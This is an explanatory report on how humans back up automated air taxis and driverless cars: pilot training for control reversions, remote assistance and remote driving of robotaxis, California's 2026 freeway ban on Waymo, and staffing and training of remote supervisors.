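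For its first few years of commercial flights, Joby plans to use pilots with thousands of flight hours. Most will come from flying aeroplanes, though some of its staff have flown the Osprey, the Harrier or the F-35. Halldale describes a separate course in which beginners will first train in a two-seat aeroplane.

Experienced pilots are a cautious choice because they have dealt with bad weather, busy airspace and equipment faults, and are more likely to recognise that something is wrong. But thousands of hours in aeroplanes also build strong habits, and few of those hours involve hovering. A pilot who is low in an aeroplane needs speed, but one drifting above a landing pad usually needs to stop. Joby's own warning to the FAA about habits from dissimilar aircraft applies to these pilots too.

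### Whether simpler controls justify less training

The case for shorter training is that the computer now does what pilots used to spend most of their lessons learning. In a helicopter, a beginner may need many hours just to learn to hover. With the controls that Joby and the F-35B use, according to The Air Current, a pilot can stop the aircraft by letting go of the stick. Making every pilot learn skills the aircraft no longer requires would cost money and keep good candidates out. The FAA estimates that the whole rule will cost about $914 million over ten years, including type ratings, simulators, dual-control aircraft and fuel reserves.

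The FAA had accepted part of this argument. In 2023, it proposed letting light-aircraft pilots already licensed for the category fly a model with simplified controls after some training and an instructor's approval. AIR VEV, a company developing a small personal aircraft, asked for the same treatment. The FAA refused, saying that this would leave pilots badly underprepared for a wholly new category and that paying passengers are entitled to a higher standard.

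ALPA argued the opposite, telling the FAA that studies of newly automated systems show a need for more training, because pilots have to master the automation and also stay able to fly with whatever functions remain after a failure. A pilots' union has an interest in demanding qualifications, just as manufacturers have an interest in cheap ones, but the evidence from other aircraft mostly supports ALPA on this point. The 747 pilots in Casner and colleagues' study had kept their basic handling skills but still made serious errors when they lost the flight computer.

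The FAA's light-aircraft proposal contains a good test of when less training is reasonable. To count as having simplified controls, an aircraft had to let the pilot choose a path without moving individual control surfaces or setting the power. Its design also had to prevent loss of control whatever the pilot did, and give the pilot a quick and safe way to end the flight. An aircraft that still met all these conditions after a failure would need little from its pilot. One that met them only until a sensor failed would be simple to fly on most days but difficult after the failure.

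Training should therefore match the hardest control mode that a pilot may have to use. One commenter on the rule proposed something similar: that the FAA decide case by case whether an aircraft needs a type rating, based partly on how it responds to failures and how hard it is to recover. The FAA preferred one rule for all aircraft until it had data from real operations.

Consider a hypothetical fleet of 200 air taxis that each fly 1,500 hours a year, and suppose pilots must handle one reversion in every 10,000 flight hours. The fleet will have 30 reversions a year. A pilot who flies 600 hours a year will meet one only about every 17 years, so training for them will seem a poor use of time. But if fully trained pilots mishandle 2% of reversions, the fleet will have a failure roughly every 20 months. If shorter training raises this to 6%, there will be almost two a year. To make up for the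 shorter training, the manufacturer would have to make reversions three times as rare.

Regular flying will not keep this skill fresh, because pilots will spend nearly all their time in the assisted mode. The FAA's simulator route allows for trainees' skills fading. If more than 90 days pass between the simulator check and the observed flight, trainees must show that they are still proficient. Once qualified, air-taxi pilots must pass a competency check every 12 months. That may be often enough for skills they use every day, but not for a control mode they almost never use. A few short simulator sessions a year, with reversions at unexpected moments, would address the problem more directly than a longer initial course.

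The FAA hopes that early operations will show whether it can relax the rules. Within three years of issuing the first commercial operating certificate for powered lift, it must by law set up a committee to advise on permanent rules. Veteran pilots may fly most of the flights in that period, so a good record would show that veterans can manage these aircraft but would be weak evidence about newcomers with less training.

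Even a year without failures would prove little. In the example above, a fleet whose pilots fail in 6% of reversions would still have about a 16% chance of handling 30 of them without a failure. The FAA could learn faster if operators reported every reversion, including the harmless ones, along with the pilot's experience and the date the pilot last practised one.

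## When the person taking over is not on board

During a reversion, an air-taxi pilot can at least feel the aircraft move and see the landing pad. A driverless taxi has nobody at the controls, so when its software cannot resolve a situation, the company running it relies on somebody in an office, perhaps in another country. Removing the driver or pilot therefore moves the handoff to a person who sees the scene late, on a screen, and without having followed the journey.

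### Remote driving and remote assistance

In remote driving, a person takes over fully, steering, braking and accelerating the vehicle over a network link. In remote assistance, the automation keeps control of the vehicle while the person answers a question, such as whether a lane is closed, or suggests a path. The automation then works out how to follow the advice or declines it.

Aurora, which runs driverless lorries in the United States, allows its remote specialists only to assist the vehicles. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares them to dispatchers who advise a human lorry driver. The lorries have no function that lets anyone outside control the steering, brakes or accelerator. Aurora also presents this as a protection against hackers.

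Tesla permits remote driving at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, which draws on the senator's questions to seven companies. In a letter quoted in TechYes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026), Tesla calls this a last resort that lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, gives its staff less control. Its assistants only advise, but a US-based team that deals with crashes can also make a stopped car move, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. TechYes gives the speed as 2 mph.

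A network delay matters less at low speed. In 0.3 seconds a car moves 1.3 metres at 10 mph, but 10 metres at 120 km/h. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay this long can make remote driving dangerous. Remote driving is therefore a reasonable way to recover a stuck car, but a poor substitute for a driver who has seven seconds to avoid an obstacle on a motorway.

### One request, from the car to the assistant and back

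Suppose a driverless taxi reaches a street where cones block the lane and a worker is waving. The table follows the taxi's request for help. The network delays are those Waymo reported for its American and overseas staff, assuming the reply takes as long as the request. The other times are invented.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| The car stops and sends a question with camera images | 0.15 s (US) or 0.25 s (overseas) |
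| The request waits for a free assistant | 0 s if somebody is free |
| The assistant notices it and turns away from the previous case | 2 s |
| The assistant works out what the scene means | 8 s |
| The assistant chooses an answer and sends it | 3 s |
| The answer travels back | 0.15 s or 0.25 s |
| The car compares the answer with what its sensors now detect, then follows or rejects it | 0.5 s |

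The exchange takes 13.8 seconds with an American assistant and 14.0 with an overseas one. For assistance, the longer overseas delay matters much less than the time people need to understand the scene, although Markey's office treats that delay as a serious risk. The street may have changed by the time the assistant answers, since a cyclist riding at 5 metres a second covers 65 metres in the 13 seconds that the assistant spends on the request.

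The car's own check is supposed to deal with this. All seven companies told the senator that their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice. That is plausible for a hazard the car can detect by itself, such as a pedestrian in its path. It is much less plausible for the problem that led the car to request help, since the car could not resolve that problem alone.

An NTSB investigation cited by Markey's office found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither point is settled, and it is also possible that a licensed assistant with a current picture misjudged it.

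If nobody answers a request for remote assistance, the vehicle has to respond safely on its own. Aurora's lorries would make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway, much like the fallback in a Level 3 car whose driver does not respond. Remote assistance is therefore safe only where the vehicle has time to wait for an answer.

### What companies and regulators have disclosed

None of the seven companies told Senator Markey how often its vehicles need help. May Mobility argued that such figures could mislead because companies count requests differently. The concern is reasonable, since Waymo reported that its cars resolve most of their requests before a human responds, according to Particle News' *Waymo Discloses Overseas Support for US Robotaxis, Says Humans Don’t Drive*, and one company might count those requests while another did not. But Markey had also asked how often human input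 changed the vehicle's plan. That would be a more useful measure, and a regulator could define it for all companies.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 vehicles that provided over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people working without a pause supply 4,200 minutes of attention an hour, and 400,000 rides a week is about 2,400 an hour, so the average ride received at most about 1.8 minutes of human attention. The real figure must be lower because assistants also wait for requests, but rides could still have received help fairly often.

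Reported delays also differ by company. One-way averages ranged from about 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, and May Mobility's worst case was 0.5 seconds. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. There is no federal standard for acceptable delay in remote assistance.

Companies have disclosed more about whom they hire. Aurora requires an American licence, at least five years of driving history and a clean record. New specialists take a course, shadow colleagues, practise with help and pass a skills assessment. They then work 12-hour shifts, with breaks away from the desk and training in managing fatigue. Twelve hours is a long time given how quickly vigilance fades, although answering questions is more active than watching a screen for a rare event.

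Waymo checks its assistants' driving history, colour vision and spatial recognition, and tests them for drugs. About half work in Arizona and Michigan and the rest in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The overseas assistants need a local licence but not an American one. This seems more concerning than the extra tenth of a second that signals take each way, because someone who learned to drive under different rules may misread a sign or a school bus. A test on the roads and signs the assistant will see would be more relevant than a licence, which is only a rough guide.

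In April 2026, California adopted licensing, permit and training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct their vehicles out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. The 30-second limit does not apply to a car's requests for help from a remote assistant. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the senator wants NHTSA to investigate and is working on federal legislation.

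### Why remote staff did not keep Waymo out of roadworks

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Walford (2026), in *No Mo’ Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving*, reports that another Waymo tried the next day to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from every freeway in the state.

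In the statement quoted in KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), the department called Waymo's driverless freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets.

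The department's stated reason is about the cars' behaviour and does not mention remote staff. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, covers 3,871 automated driving systems and describes earlier incidents of the same kind. In six events in Phoenix in April, cars drove past ramp closure signs, and on one day in May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. The report attributes the Bay Area incidents to software that failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

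The filing mentions remote assistance only as part of the remedy. Besides new software, Waymo introduced changes to enable "more Remote Assistance capability" when a car has entered a freeway construction zone. Neither the filing nor the DMV's stated reason includes a claim that a remote assistant was at fault for letting a car in.

Waymo's remote assistants may have had no chance to prevent the entries. According to Particle News' account of the company's letter, they advise only when the car requests help, and they do not passively watch live video. If the car does not detect a problem, such as a closed lane, it sends no request and the assistants cannot correct the mistake. The Ford drivers in San Antonio and Philadelphia were in a similar position, because their cars failed to detect other vehicles and so never warned them.

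Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June with the remedy in place, so the November entries show that the remedy was not enough. The extra assistance could at best have helped the three cars leave sooner. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it reopens the freeways. Waymo is still testing there with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can see a row of cones even if the car does not request help with it.

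### How many assistants a fleet needs

The average number of assistants that a fleet keeps busy is

$$L = N \times q \times \frac{m}{60}$$

where $N$ is the number of vehicles on the road, $q$ the number of requests per vehicle-hour and $m$ the minutes that each request takes. A hypothetical fleet of 60 cars that each ask for help once an hour, for two minutes at a time, keeps two assistants busy on average.

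Two assistants would not be enough, because requests arrive at uneven intervals. The table uses a standard queueing model in which requests arrive at random and some take longer to handle than others.

| Assistants on duty | Requests that have to wait | Average wait for those that do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44% | 2 minutes |
| 4 | 17% | 1 minute |
| 5 | 6% | 40 seconds |

Even five assistants may be too few, although each would be busy only 40% of the time, because the model treats each car's trouble as independent of the others'. Waymo's cars entered construction zones in groups, with five events in Phoenix on one day, seven cars in the Bay Area on another and three in Burlingame. Cars that run the same software and meet the same roadworks will tend to fail together and, when they do detect a problem, to request help at the same time.

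If a burst water main closed a junction, 20 of the 60 cars might request help at once. If all five assistants were free and each request still took two minutes, the last five cars would wait six minutes. The average load for that hour would rise only from 2.0 to 2.7 assistants, so the delay would be hard to spot in an hourly report. A six-minute wait is a nuisance on a side street but could be fatal in a freeway lane at night, because other cars may not detect a stationary vehicle in time.

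A company could keep reserve staff for such moments, or let one answer apply to every car at the same junction. Sharing an answer is cheaper and much faster, but a single wrong answer would send 20 cars the wrong way.

### One supervisor for several aircraft

An aircraft has even less time to wait for help, because it uses energy while it stays in the air. Companies nevertheless want one person to supervise several aircraft, since a separate remote pilot for each would save little on wages. Engineers call this arrangement "m:N", for $m$ operators who share responsibility for $N$ aircraft. According to Neogi and colleagues, the FAA already approves some of these operations with small drones on a case-by-case basis.

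Take one supervisor with five aircraft, each of which needs attention for six minutes an hour at random times. The average load is only half a person. But the chance that at least two aircraft need attention at the same moment is

$$1 - 0.9^5 - 5 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.08$$

or about five minutes in every hour. A thunderstorm that affects all five at once would make this far worse. Between such moments the supervisor has little to do. Neogi and colleagues warn about both extremes, because too little stimulation slows people's responses and too much information overwhelms them.

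The supervisor also has to notice faults that nobody reports. Neogi and colleagues describe how Amy Pritchett's group at Penn State studied this with a computer simulation of a drone cookie-delivery service. In one simulated day, five electric aircraft flew 30 missions, or 60 flights. One aircraft had a degraded battery, and if nobody noticed, it would eventually take off without enough energy to complete its flight.

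The simulation divided the work among several agents. When authority and responsibility for a task did not match, it generated a monitoring task for the responsible agent. The researchers compared basic, full and extended monitoring, and measured how often each detected the weak battery and raised a false alarm.

No form of monitoring detected the fault perfectly. Accuracy varied significantly with what information each agent had and when they checked. Monitoring also gave the agents more work and required them to share more information. When they had too much to do, they delayed checks until the checks could no longer help.

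These agents were software, so the results do not show how often a real supervisor would miss a weak battery. They do show that even a person who never gets bored or tired can miss the fault, either by checking before the evidence appears or by not having the battery data. Skipped checks also tend to go unnoticed until something goes wrong, whereas a late delivery brings an immediate complaint. Airline crews guard against this with procedures that explicitly require monitoring, and Pritchett's group suggests that drone operators may need similar procedures.

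Flight trials can test such arrangements with real people, but what they prove depends heavily on whether the aircraft carries a safety pilot. An uneventful flight with a pilot on board is weak evidence about the supervisor on the ground, because the pilot may have corrected what the supervisor missed. The federal programme for flying new aircraft before certification could provide much better evidence if operators recorded every such correction. An uncrewed flight tests the remote arrangement directly, but nobody is on board to correct a fault the supervisor misses.

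### What training can do for remote staff

Remote staff are easier to train than private drivers. Their employer can select them, test them every few months and take them off duty when they are tired. Software updates are also less of a problem, because the company can teach them about a change before it takes effect.

Training can teach assistants to read a scene quickly, know the local traffic rules, understand exactly what the vehicle is requesting, and keep it stopped when they are unsure. Keeping it stopped may be hard when a passenger is complaining and ten more requests are waiting. For aircraft, *The Role of Resilience in Advanced Air Mobility* (Henneberry, Ziakkas and colleagues, 2026) recommends practice with realistic scenarios, degraded systems and unexpected behaviour by the automation. The paper is a theoretical review without new experiments, but Landman and colleagues' results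 with pilots support its emphasis on varied practice.

Supervisors who share a fleet also need to practise handing aircraft to one another. Neogi and colleagues stress that team members should see the same data at the same time. If one supervisor hands over an aircraft without mentioning that its battery has been draining faster than usual, the next has no reason to check the battery.

Even well-trained assistants will make many errors across a large fleet. Suppose a fleet sends 10,000 questions a day, assistants get one answer in 1,000 wrong, and the vehicles reject 90% of the wrong answers. The vehicles will still act on one wrong answer every day. Halving either the assistants' error rate through training or the number of questions through better software would reduce this to one every two days.

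Other limits do not depend on the assistant's skill. Training cannot enable an assistant to answer a question the car never sends, see a sign outside the camera's view, or handle five urgent requests at once. It cannot shorten the network delay either, though it can teach assistants to allow for it.

Companies could test how well their training works by mixing recorded cases with known answers into the assistants' normal work. The recordings should include rare and misleading scenes, such as a school bus whose stop sign is partly hidden, and should sometimes arrive during a rush. Companies would then learn how often busy assistants are wrong, without waiting for a real car to follow their advice.
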